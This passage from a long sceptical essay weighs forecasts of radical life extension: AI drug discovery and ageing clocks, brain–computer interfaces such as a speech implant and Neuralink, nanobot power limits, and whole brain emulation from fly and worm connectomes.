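Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with AI, is the clearest example of shortening the first step. For 22 drug candidates between 2021 and 2024, it reported an average of 13 months from starting a project to choosing a molecule. One of its drugs, rentosertib, is being developed for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lethal scarring of the lungs. AI helped find both the target and the molecule, and the company had its candidate in about 18 months. Human trials began in 2021, and in November 2024 the company announced the first results on whether the drug worked. The full report of that trial, published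 in 2025, covered 71 patients. It found that over 12 weeks, the volume of air patients could breathe out rose by 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on placebo. This is encouraging, but the trial was small and short.

It is harder to tell whether AI also makes drugs more likely to succeed. *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had passed phase 1 and four of ten had passed phase 2. The phase 1 success rate is well above the usual 52 percent. This may be because AI helps to avoid toxic molecules, but companies may also have chosen easier targets. The phase 2 result is weak evidence, because at the usual success rate of 29 percent there is about a one-in-three chance that at least four of ten drugs would pass.

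Later results are mixed. In 2025 Recursion, another AI drug company, dropped a treatment for malformed blood vessels in the brain after longer follow-up failed to confirm early signs of benefit. Takeda reported the same year that zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug designed with heavy use of computation, had succeeded in two phase 3 trials. If the 2024 figures hold for the first two phases and the usual success rates apply after that, about 18 percent of AI-discovered drugs would reach patients, instead of the usual 8 percent. That would more than double the number of drugs that succeed from each year's trials, but wouldn't make any trial shorter.

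### Why proof takes so long

Trials of ageing treatments also need many participants or many years, because few people die in any one year unless they are already old or ill. A trial needs about 2,800 deaths to detect a 10 percent fall in death rates reliably. A trial of American men who start at 70 would have to follow about 23,000 of them for five years to record that many deaths. The risk of death at 40 is about a thirteenth of the risk at 70, so a drug that people must start young would need a far larger trial or one that lasts several decades.

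Researchers could save most of that time with a biological marker that reliably stands in for death. The leading candidates are ageing clocks, formulas that estimate a person's biological age, usually from a blood sample. Most use DNA methylation, a type of chemical mark that changes with age. Researchers build a clock by taking samples from many people and fitting a formula that predicts age, later death or the pace of decline.

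A clock that predicts death in untreated people may still be a poor measure of whether a treatment works. The drug torcetrapib, for example, improved patients' cholesterol but not their survival. Before a trial could use a clock's reading in place of deaths, researchers would have to show that when a treatment lowers the reading, deaths fall by a predictable amount. *The Epigenetic Aging–Cancer Continuum* says that no epigenetic clock has been validated this way for cancer or overall survival.

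Epigenetic clocks respond to treatment. *Responsiveness of epigenetic aging biomarkers to longevity interventions in humans* applied 16 of them to 51 human studies and found the strongest and most consistent responses in clocks that predict death or the pace of ageing. The results show which clocks are worth using, but not whether the people whose readings fell will live longer. *When to Trust Epigenetic Clocks* warns that research into what such changes mean is still at a very early stage.

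Vitamin D shows how an epigenetic clock might mislead. A news item in FoundMyFitness' *How AI Could Accelerate Longevity Research* reports that 16 weeks of vitamin D reversed epigenetic ageing by 1.85 years in overweight and obese African Americans. If they had become that much younger, their death rate should have fallen by about 15 percent. In VITAL, a trial of nearly 26,000 Americans, about five years of vitamin D had no clear effect on deaths, and the results make a 15 percent fall very unlikely. The comparison isn't exact because the doses and participants differed, but it is a good reason to wait for data on deaths before trusting an epigenetic clock.

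*Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test* (Garth, 2026) reports that six clocks based on blood proteins showed a younger biological age in the rentosertib trial. The patients had lung fibrosis, which may itself alter those proteins, so a drug that treats the lungs could lower the readings without slowing ageing elsewhere in the body. A trial in healthy older people would be a better test of whether the drug slows ageing.

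### Could AI compress a century of biology?

Amodei makes the strongest case for optimism. In his essay he predicts that powerful AI could achieve in 5 to 10 years what would take human biologists 50 to 100, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". His main reason is that he thinks discoveries like CRISPR drive most of the progress in biology, and that AI could make them much more often. He also argues that many trials are long because the drugs barely work, since a large effect shows up quickly. Covid vaccines, for example, went from design to authorisation in under a year.

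Amodei suggests that the human lifespan could double to 150. He notes that average lifespans nearly doubled in the twentieth century and that some drugs already lengthen the maximum lifespan of rodents by 25 percent or more. He guesses that the most important missing tool is a reliable marker of ageing, one that a treatment can't improve without improving health. That seems right, and his forecast therefore depends on validating such a marker. Nobody will reach 150 within ten years even if the treatments work completely, so the first evidence of success would be marker readings and fewer deaths among old people.

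Some biologists share his optimism. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz expects AI and improving treatments to keep more people healthy until the next therapies arrive, according to FoundMyFitness. The page cites SELECT, a trial of the weight-loss drug semaglutide in people with heart disease who were overweight or obese. Over about 3.3 years, roughly a fifth fewer people died on the drug than on placebo. Under the Gompertz law, being two and a half years younger would lower the risk of death by the same amount. SELECT shows that a trial can prove within a few years that a drug for a common condition saves lives, if the participants are at high enough risk. But it found a single gain in one group of patients, and escape velocity would need new gains every year for everyone.

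Sceptical researchers reply that success in animals has rarely carried over to people. In 2005, 28 of them objected to de Grey's programme in *Science Fact and the SENS Agenda*, partly because none of its proposed therapies had lengthened the life of any organism. One of those therapies, removing senescent cells, has since done so in mice. But results in mice still may not carry over to people. Eating much less, the oldest known treatment, can lengthen a mouse's life by 30 percent or more. In rhesus monkeys, one long trial found that it improved survival and another didn't, and the comparison took nearly thirty years.

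The critics Ynetnews describes share Sarosiek's worry about the body's complexity. A change that helps one organ may harm another, as the liver failures in reprogrammed mice show. Kurzweil hopes simulated patients will reveal such effects in advance. But a simulation would need long-term data on how treated people age, and those data don't exist yet. Ledford quotes Matt Kaeberlein, co-founder of a preventive medicine company, who sees a big upside in reprogramming but thinks the risk of catastrophic side effects is high.

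I expect any speed-up in biological research to show up first in mice, because a lifespan experiment takes about three years and needs no approval for human use. The largest lifespan gain for female mice in Lamming's table rose from 26 percent in 2014 to 35 percent in 2025, though in different strains. Most of that work predates today's AI. If AI can speed up research on ageing as much as Amodei expects, much larger gains in mice should appear by the early 2030s.

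## Connecting living brains to computers

Besides relying on medicine, Kurzweil expects people to link their brains to computers during the 2030s, and his date of 2045 depends on that link. Brain–computer interfaces already exist, and most people in the current trials are paralysed or have lost their speech.

### From electrode to word

The best-documented speech implant belongs to a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. In 2023, when he was 45, surgeons placed four small arrays of 64 electrodes each in the part of his cortex that controls speech. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues followed him for almost two years and reported the results in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026).

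When a neuron fires, it produces a voltage spike that lasts about a millisecond. Each electrode is close enough to a few neurons to pick up their spikes, and the system samples every electrode 30,000 times a second. Software counts a spike when the voltage drops by at least 4.5 times the electrode's typical noise level. It also measures the signal's power in the frequency range where spikes occur. These two measurements from each of 256 electrodes give the system 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds.

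A neural network turns those numbers into probabilities for the 39 sounds of American English, updated every 80 milliseconds. Language models then find the most likely words in a vocabulary of 125,000. The words appear on a screen, and a synthesiser can speak them in an imitation of the man's old voice. The system decodes his attempts to move his mouth and throat, which no longer produce intelligible speech, and doesn't read thoughts in general.

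He used the implant at home for more than 3,800 hours and kept a full-time job. He averaged 56 words a minute, compared with six or seven through expert interpreters or a head-controlled mouse. When he tried to say prompted sentences aloud, the system got more than 99 percent of the words right. Mouthing them silently was faster and less tiring, but accuracy fell to 96.5 percent. In everyday use, 53 percent of his sentences were exactly right on the first attempt. He corrected another 13 percent and rated 26 percent as mostly correct.

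More than 90 percent of the electrodes on each array could still detect spikes after 19 months, which is encouraging because scarring and movement can ruin such recordings. But the evidence comes from one man. Wires run through his skin to a cart of computers, and his carers need about 20 minutes to set the system up each day. Earlier speech implants made far more mistakes. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* describes one that reached 78 words a minute but got a quarter of the words wrong.

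### Neuralink's cursor

Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, makes a wireless device with 1,024 electrodes on flexible threads. A surgical robot inserts the threads into the brain. The company had 21 participants in late January 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, and the site's October update gives no later count.

Neuralink's early implants had serious faults. Threads pulled out of the brain of the first patient, Noland Arbaugh, and 80 to 85 percent of his electrodes stopped working. Musk estimated that about 400 of the second patient's 1,024 electrodes were working, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Neuralink then changed its methods. It reports a better signal in 18 of the next 20 people. It also reports no serious harm from the device.

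Researchers measure cursor control in bits per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Choosing one square from a 14 by 14 grid conveys about 7.6 bits, so a person who picks a correct square every 2.6 seconds sends 2.9 bits per second. The man with ALS reached that rate by imagining hand movements. An eye tracker reached 0.8 bits per second on the same grid, but with larger squares it was faster than his implant, at 2.6 bits per second compared with 1.7.

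Several Neuralink participants have reached 8 to 10 bits per second, about what an able-bodied person achieves with a mouse. Arbaugh reached 9.51 with only about 15 percent of his electrodes active, according to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*. That is roughly 150 electrodes, fewer than the man with ALS has, so the number of electrodes is a poor guide to what a user can do.

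Musk wrote at the end of 2025 that Neuralink would start high-volume production and almost fully automated surgery in 2026 (Becker's Hospital Review, *Elon Musk*). In July 2026 the company showed a participant steering a powered wheelchair, but the device was still in clinical trials (钛媒体, *420亿估值背后*, 2026). Tesla Mag's October update lists no regulatory approval.

### Getting signals into the brain

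Sending signals into the brain is harder. An electrode stimulates by passing a small current, which makes nearby neurons fire regardless of their normal functions, whereas a natural sensation activates particular neurons in a particular order.

Brain stimulation can already provide a useful sense of touch. In 2021 Sharlene Flesher and colleagues gave a paralysed man a robotic arm that stimulated the touch area of his cortex when its fingers met an object. His median time for grasping and moving objects fell from 20.9 seconds to 10.2. Speech implants usually don't send signals back to the brain, so their users check the output by reading or listening. *Full‐Stack Architectures for Intelligent Brain‐Computer Interfaces* describes one that produces a voice within 10 milliseconds, which lets the user hear himself almost as he would in normal speech.

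The most successful input device is the cochlear implant, which has restored useful hearing to many of its roughly one million users. It stimulates the nerve in the inner ear with no more than about two dozen electrodes, and the brain does the remaining processing. Restoring vision has been more difficult. In a trial published in 2025, a newer retinal implant called PRIMA gave 26 of the 32 people who completed a year a meaningful improvement in reading an eye chart. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, had called retinal implants altogether unsuccessful because every recipient remained legally blind, but the PRIMA result makes that judgement look too harsh.

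These devices convey sensations. Nobody has yet used one to put a fact, a memory or a skill into a person's brain.

### Ten bits per second

Musk's long-term aim for Neuralink is a connection fast enough for people to keep up with AI, because he thinks fingers are too slow. Zheng and Meister, biologists at Caltech, argue that the fingers aren't the problem. They estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in about a billion.

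Their main example is a skilled typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or two words a second. English text is so predictable that each character adds only about one bit, so the typist's rate is

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

Differences in how hard the typist hits a key don't count, because they don't change the text. Meister told The Transmitter that a typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and that choosing one of them takes about 10 bits.

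Tasks that separate perception from movement give similar rates, so slow fingers can't explain the result. In blindfolded speedcubing, a player studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. A record holder took in the arrangement in 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds reached 17.7 bits per second.

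The table compares implants with natural channels. It converts words to bits in the same way as the typing example and ignores errors.

| Channel | Speed | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Speech implant, man with ALS | 56 words a minute | 4.7 |
| Neuralink typing with imagined fingers, best result | 40 words a minute | 3.3 |
| Neuralink cursor, best participants | | 8 to just over 10 |
| Able-bodied mouse user | | 8 to 10 |
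| Skilled typist | 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Speaker giving a presentation | 160 words a minute | 13 |

The figure of 10 bits per second is rough. Zheng and Meister list rates from about 5 bits per second for simple choices to between 28 and 50 for reading and recognising objects. The rate also depends heavily on what is counted. Speech carries about 39 bits per second counted by its sounds but about 13 counted by its words, according to *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025). A fivefold error would matter to someone using an implant, but it would hardly reduce the gap between the information rates of behaviour and the senses.

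Critics also object to what the estimate leaves out. Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski published a reply in 2025, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. Zimmer (2024) reported in *The New York Times* that Sauerbrei accepts the figure for conscious tasks but thinks it ignores the unconscious control of movement. Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, estimates that posture alone requires about 465 bits per second. Angle runs Paradromics, which promotes high-capacity implants, but the point is sound. Controlling every muscle of a paralysed body through an implant would require far more than 10 bits per second, unless the machine handled balance by itself.

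People might also think faster than their actions show. Nobody has measured this hidden thinking, and *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) leaves open how much of it there is. Meister told *Scientific American* that it is a deep mystery why people can't have a thousand thoughts in parallel. Until someone explains this limit, nobody can rule out that an implant could change it.

### What a wider channel would add

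If the estimate holds, better implants could still double or triple the rate at which the man with ALS communicates, from under 5 bits per second to the 10 of a healthy typist or the 13 of a healthy speaker. More electrodes would also reduce errors and allow finer control of a robotic arm. But a healthy person can already speak to a computer at 13 bits per second without surgery, so an implant would add little speed.

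Paradromics says in *Think Fast* that its device transfers more than 200 bits per second. This is a hardware benchmark, and a user would still have to decide what to say. Jiang distinguishes between the signals a device can record, the states a computer can decode, and what the user is willing to confirm as a message. A more sensitive implant might pick up a word that the user considered and rejected, so the user would need to spend time approving the output.

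Jiang also doubts that anyone could upload a physical skill. A pianist's brain has adjusted over years to one pair of hands, with their own reach and strength, and the same pattern of activity would not fit someone else's hands. Stimulation might speed up practice, but the learner would still have to practise. Jiang leaves open whether facts and abstract ideas could be written directly into the brain.

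Kurzweil wants computers in the cloud to serve as an extra layer of neocortex, exchanging signals with the brain as one region does with another. This is more ambitious than fast dictation, and the limit on behaviour doesn't apply to such signals. About 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of the brain, and Zheng and Meister estimate that a typical cortical neuron transmits about 10 bits per second. At that rate, the fibres together could carry about 2 billion bits per second.

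However, the two halves of the brain already have that connection, and the person still acts at about 10 bits per second. So extra neocortex might improve people's decisions without letting them act much faster. A connected AI could help a person choose better actions, but an AI on a phone can give that kind of help too.

A link with 200 million channels would also have about 200,000 times as many as Neuralink's, which has 1,024. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found in 2011 that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that pace, Neuralink's count would still be below 7,000 in 2045 and wouldn't reach 200 million until about 2150. The trend could break, since researchers have already used microscopes to record about a million neurons at once in mice, though this required genetically altered neurons and a window in the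 skull.

### Electronics that travel in the blood

Kurzweil proposes avoiding surgery by sending billions of nanobots into the brain through its capillaries. This route makes anatomical sense because most neurons lie within a few hundredths of a millimetre of a capillary.

*A nonsurgical brain implant enabled through a cell–electronics hybrid for focal neuromodulation* (Yadav, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest real device, built by a team at MIT. The team made light-powered electronic devices smaller than a cell and bonded them to monocytes, immune cells that move towards inflammation. They injected these hybrids into the veins of mice. The monocytes carried the electronics into an inflamed part of the brain, where the devices stimulated neurons with a precision of 30 micrometres.

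This solves two problems that nanobots would face. The immune system normally clears foreign particles from the blood, and the blood–brain barrier, a tight layer of cells lining the brain's blood vessels, keeps most of them out of the brain. According to MIT News' *New therapeutic brain implants could defy the need for surgery*, the living cells disguise the electronics from the immune system and squeeze through the barrier without damaging it. The Scientist's *Cell-Electronic Hybrid Chips Could Enable Surgery-Free Brain Implants* reports that the hybrids are about 10 micrometres across. That is wider than many capillaries, but monocytes can change shape to get through.

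The devices can't do most of what Kurzweil needs. They stimulate neurons but don't record from them, although the team is exploring sensors. Monocytes carry the devices to inflammation, which a healthy brain doesn't have, so the team hopes to use other cell types to reach other targets. In November 2025 the team hoped to begin human trials within three years. The NIH Common Fund, which reviewed its page on the work in July 2026, still treats the devices' safety and effectiveness in people as undetermined.

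Researchers at Cornell reported a recording device in the same month. It is about 300 micrometres long, smaller than a grain of salt, and it used light to send signals from the brains of mice for more than a year. But surgeons had to implant it, and it is far too big for a capillary.

Power is a bigger obstacle than space. Two hundred million spherical devices 10 micrometres across would have a total volume of about 0.1 millilitres. But an amplifier sensitive enough to record spikes typically uses around a microwatt, so 200 million of them would give off about 200 watts in an organ that runs on about 20. If the brain could safely absorb one extra watt, each device would have to record and transmit on 5 billionths of a watt, about 1/200 of what the amplifier alone uses now.

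Providing one device for each of the neocortex's roughly 16 billion neurons would be much harder. At the same size, the devices would take up more than 8 millilitres, while all the brain's blood vessels hold only about 50 or 60. The devices would risk blocking many capillaries, and the power budget would shrink to about 60 trillionths of a watt per device.

The devices would also have to send their data out. Radio is a poor choice because an antenna 10 micrometres long works best at wavelengths that water absorbs within a very short distance. Near-infrared light and ultrasound travel further through tissue, but a human skull blocks much more of either than a mouse's does. A receiver would also have to tell millions of faint signals apart.

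Such machines would break no known law of physics. A bacterium fits inside a capillary, and it senses its surroundings and swims on about a trillionth of a watt. But no bacterium sends data through a skull, and the MIT team needed more than six years to get stimulation working in mice. A safe nanobot network linking healthy people to the cloud therefore looks very unlikely in the 2030s.

The companies that share Kurzweil's aim have simpler plans. Subsense, which he joined as an adviser in September 2026, is developing an interface based on inhaled nanoparticles, according to *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026). A nanoparticle is a very small piece of material, without the programmable machinery of a nanobot.

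Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, announced itself in January 2026 with $252 million in funding, some of it from OpenAI. It wants to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes, exchange information by ultrasound and avoid implants in brain tissue, according to Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026). Existing ultrasound methods mostly track blood flow, which lags behind neural activity by about a second, so they are too slow to decode speech sound by sound. Molecules that respond directly to a neuron's activity might be faster. Merge Labs says it is thinking in decades rather than years, which fits the current technology better than Kurzweil's schedule does.

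### Why an implant doesn't prevent death

The man with ALS can talk to his family again, but his implant does not slow the disease. If he dies, the computers will still hold many of his sentences and a decoder trained on his brain activity, but the decoder cannot produce anything more without signals from his neurons.

An implant would help someone survive the death of the brain only if the functions that matter, such as memory and judgement, moved to the machine and kept working there without the original brain tissue. No experiment has done this. The closest work concerns the hippocampus, a region the brain needs to form new memories. In 2011 Theodore Berger and colleagues used a drug to block signals within the hippocampus of rats. A computer model predicted the missing signals from upstream activity, electrodes delivered them, and the rats did better on a memory task. The machine replaced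 one link in a circuit, but the rest of the rat's brain still had to supply the input and use the output.

In 2018 Robert Hampson, Berger and others stimulated the hippocampus in people with epilepsy, using patterns from each patient's own brain. Scores on memory tests improved by about 35 percent. This is augmentation, because the memories were still in the patient's brain and would be lost when it died.

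Depending on a machine can add to the risk. Suppose a person's brain has a 5 percent chance of failing in a given year and an essential machine has a 1 percent chance. If the person needs both, the yearly risk is about 6 percent. If either were enough on its own and they failed independently, the chance of losing both in the same year would be 0.05 percent. Present implants offer no such backup, and they also depend on their makers staying in business. Zheng and Meister note that the main companies behind the early retinal implants went out of business, leaving patients with abandoned hardware in their eyes.

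A person would get the lower risk only if the machine had its own working version of whatever the brain does that matters. Engineers could try to build this version gradually by replacing the brain part by part, though whether the person would survive that is a separate question. They could also try to copy the whole brain at once, but they would first need a far more detailed record of it than any implant can make.

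## Scanning and emulating a brain

Kurzweil's mind backups would require recording a brain in enough detail for a computer to do what it does. Whole brain emulation is the attempt to reproduce what a particular brain does in a computer model. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a detailed roadmap for it in 2008, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews the progress since then.

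### Copying a brain and imitating a person

The report distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation only has to give the same outputs as the brain, while the parts of an emulation must also affect one another as the parts of the brain do. A chatbot trained on someone's diary is a simulation. It can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably make one up. An emulation would either find the memory or report that it was missing.

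Several companies already sell chatbots based on the messages of people who have died. Kurzweil and his daughter Amy built one from the writings of his father Fredric, a conductor who died in 1970. It answered questions only with sentences Fredric had written, so it couldn't invent memories or say anything new.

Suppose someone leaves behind ten million words. At five bits per word, the rate used earlier for the typist, that is 50 million bits. A human brain has roughly a hundred trillion connections, so even one bit for each would be two million times as much. Much of that information may have nothing to do with memory or character, but a chatbot can't recover a memory that left no trace in the person's words.

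### The steps

Researchers preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them. Modellers then have to work out how each cell and synapse behaves, run the model and compare it with the original.

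| Step | What is lost if it fails | Furthest point so far |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the tissue | The structure decays before anyone can read it | Whole pig brains, in the laboratory |
| Image it | Thin fibres and synapses are missing from the record | Whole fly and larval zebrafish brains |
| Trace the wiring | Neurons get connections that belong to others | Whole worm and fly nervous systems |
| Infer how cells and synapses behave | A correctly wired model responds wrongly | Partial, even in worms |
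| Run the model | The copy is too slow to live in real time, or never starts | Whole fly brains, with simplified neurons |
| Check it | Nobody can tell a copy from a good imitation | A few behaviours in worms and flies |

Slicing destroys the brain, so a person could make only one backup this way, after death. Kurzweil hopes that nanobots will scan living brains from the inside, but these nanobots would face the same power and data transmission problems as nanobots that link the brain to a computer.

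### The maps so far

The first connectome, published in 1986, covered the 300 or so neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. It took about 15 years and combined images from several worms. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, September 2026) maps a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. The map contains over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, and is the largest brain map to date by number of neurons, according to *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026).

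Maps of mammal brains still cover only fragments. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the brain, containing roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software detected the synapses, and people have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. The project also recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the same tissue while the mouse was alive, which makes the map far more useful to modellers. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. When Zanichelli and colleagues wrote, people had fully proofread 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

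### From fly to mouse to human

At a resolution of 10 nanometres, a cubic millimetre contains 10^15 image points, or 2,000 terabytes of data at two bytes per point. The table applies this to whole brains and compares two costs per neuron. The higher cost, about $100, is Zanichelli and colleagues' estimate for recent larval zebrafish projects, down from $16,500 for the first worm map. The lower cost, $1.43, comes from Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, which argues that new methods could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million.

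| | Fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the brain | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Volume in cubic millimetres | 0.04 | 500 | 1.2 million |
| Raw images in terabytes | 80 | 1 million | 2.4 billion |
| Cost at $100 per neuron | $14 million | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| Cost at $1.43 per neuron | $200,000 | $100 million | $123 billion |

If the cost depends on brain volume instead of the number of neurons, mapping a human brain at the lower price would cost about $240 billion. A rich country could afford that over several decades, but nobody has yet mapped even a mouse brain at the lower price. Data storage may be an easier problem. AI compression has shrunk brain images by a factor of up to 128, which would reduce the data for a human brain to about 19 million terabytes.

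AI has made the biggest difference to tracing. In an early fly project, people took an average of 11.2 hours to reconstruct one neuron. For FlyWire, a map of a female fly's brain finished in 2024, AI did most of the tracing, and people spent about 19 minutes proofreading each neuron. A mouse brain would take 780 million hours at the first rate and 22 million at the second. The second figure is probably too low, because mouse neurons are much longer than fly neurons.

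Even a small error rate matters when software traces a nerve fibre over a long distance. A fibre 10 centimetres long passes through 2.5 million slices if each is 40 nanometres thick. Software that lost the fibre once in a million slices would make two or three mistakes along the way, and each could attach the rest of the fibre to the wrong cell.

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that proofreading a mouse connectome would cost $7 billion to $21 billion and that the whole project could take 17 years. Asimov Press bases its much lower figure of $100 million on three advances. One is PATHFINDER, a Google tracing system that it says can proofread 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. At that rate a mouse brain would still take about 7.4 million hours. If people had to supervise all those hours, the entire $100 million would pay them about $13 an hour. The plan therefore also needs the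 other two advances to work on whole brains. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue up to twenty times so that ordinary light can show its details, and protein barcodes give each neuron its own colour.

Running a brain emulation may be easier than mapping the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a mouse brain with simplified neurons would need 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. At the same amount per neuron, a human brain would need 1,300 to 2,600 terabytes, which the largest supercomputers already have. The real figure is probably higher because human neurons have more synapses. Moving signals between chips fast enough is also a problem.

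A simulation on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer has modeled the whole mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*. Its builders used databases of typical cell types and connections instead of one animal's wiring, so it isn't a copy of any individual mouse's brain.

### Why a wiring map may not be enough

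A simple model shows what a connectome leaves open. Suppose a neuron's total input is

input = n₁w₁x₁ + n₂w₂x₂ + …

where n is the number of synapses from each neighbouring cell, w is the strength of each synapse (negative if it inhibits) and x is how fast the neighbour fires. A wiring map gives n. Now take a neuron with ten synapses from an excitatory cell and ten from an inhibitory one, both firing at the same rate. If the excitatory synapses are 20 percent stronger, the input pushes the neuron to fire. If they are 20 percent weaker, it keeps the neuron silent. The map is the same in both cases.

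Learning often changes w without changing n, so two brains could have the same wiring map and different memories. Electron microscope images give some information about a synapse's strength because they show its size, and in 2021 Simone Holler and colleagues found that larger synapses in mouse cortex are also stronger. To estimate strengths from images, modellers would need that relationship to hold well across many kinds of cell, and they don't know how precise the strengths need to be.

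The molecular state of the cells matters too. Ion channels determine how easily a neuron fires, receptors determine how it responds to each chemical signal, and hormones can change the behaviour of whole circuits. A hungry fly and a fed one react differently to the same food, even if their wiring is the same. Standard electron microscopy reveals little about these molecules, though expansion microscopy can label some of them.

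*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, October 2026) shows how such gaps affect a working model. The researchers simulated a female fly's brain and nerve cord from its wiring, without training the model. In the simulation, an odour activated 68 percent of the cells that store smell memories, compared with 5 to 10 percent in a real fly. To get a realistic response, the researchers had to reduce the output of one class of synapse to 15 percent of its predicted strength. The signal for an escape jump also didn't reach a motor neuron until they added an electrical junction that the map didn't show.

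The worm gives reason not to expect too much from wiring alone. Researchers have had its wiring map for forty years, but the best models reproduce only a few of its behaviours. OpenWorm, a volunteer project launched in 2011, can simulate basic crawling. BAAIWorm, published in 2024, models 136 neurons in detail and makes a virtual worm zigzag towards a chemical. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in living worms and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of them. The signals often didn't follow the routes expected from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they aren't connected to.

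The worm may be an unusually hard case, since it relies heavily on such chemicals and many of its neurons don't fire ordinary spikes. But it is cheap to breed, and researchers can record about half its neurons at once, a far larger share than anyone can record in a mammal's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want researchers to learn how structure predicts behaviour in small animals, then apply what they learn to larger brains. This plan needs data that combine an animal's wiring and activity, and Google has released a preliminary dataset of this kind for one larval zebrafish.

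### Flies that run on their wiring

Fly models have done better than past attempts to model the worm would suggest. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of more than 127,000 neurons from the FlyWire map. Each neuron added up its inputs and fired when the total passed a threshold. They tuned only one number, the strength shared by all synapses. The model matched 91 percent of 164 experimental results, mostly about which neurons take part in feeding and in cleaning the antennae. It had no body, and it left out learning, hunger and electrical junctions between cells.

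In March 2026 the company Eon Systems put a version of this model into a virtual body. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced the result in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) and said the fly had "91% behavior accuracy". That figure appears to come from the 2024 tests of the model without a body, so it doesn't measure how closely the fly in the company's video behaves like a real one.

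Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), makes much more modest claims. The brain model sends a few signals, such as "turn" or "go forward", to separate controllers that move the legs. Those controllers had already learned to walk by imitating real flies. The team set by hand how strongly the brain's signals affect the body, and the fly's vision was "decorative", with little influence on what it did. Eon also warns against treating the fly as proof that structure alone can produce all of a fly's behaviour.

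Kenneth Hayworth, who takes uploading seriously and advises the company, had told it not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of the 2025 report on brain emulation, told The Transmitter in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that it was fair to say the model isn't a full copy of a fly. "Embodied model" would be a more accurate name.

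*The digital sphinx*, by Bing Brunton's team at the University of Washington, shows that a virtual fly's ability to walk is weak evidence that the brain model driving it is accurate. The team connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained an artificial network to translate between the two. The fly walked, even though worms have no legs. Reviewers for the journal eLife agreed with the warning but wanted better controls. One noted that the worm's circuits also produce rhythms, which could help with walking, and another wanted to see whether a random network would do as well.

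Minnick and colleagues ran that kind of control on their untrained model, and their results are the best evidence so far that a fly's wiring matters. Their virtual fly had to find 32 odour sources behind walls. With the measured wiring, it reached 95 percent of them. When they shuffled the connections but kept each neuron's number of inputs and outputs, it reached 18 percent, while wandering at random would find about 7 percent. When they replayed the successful fly's leg commands with its senses switched off, it reached only 2 percent, so the fly was responding to what it smelled.

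The researchers still supplied a rule that turned the firing of leg neurons into forward steps. When they stimulated one steering neuron, the virtual fly turned the opposite way from a real one. Other controls may make wiring look less important in some models. *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (2026) cites a fly vision model whose advantage over shuffled wiring largely disappeared when both versions started from the same random settings.

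None of these models has reproduced anything the scanned fly had learned. The virtual fly of Minnick and colleagues could learn to avoid an odour, but that was a new memory. Even genetically identical flies have lasting individual habits, such as a preference for left or right turns. A stronger test would be to record a fly's habits and teach it something before scanning it, then see whether the emulation has the same habits and remembers the lesson.

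### Preserving a brain for later

Nobody can scan a whole human brain yet, so some people hope to preserve theirs until someone can. Cryonics organisations store several hundred people at very low temperatures after legal death. Many of their supporters hope future doctors will revive the original body, while others would accept an emulation.

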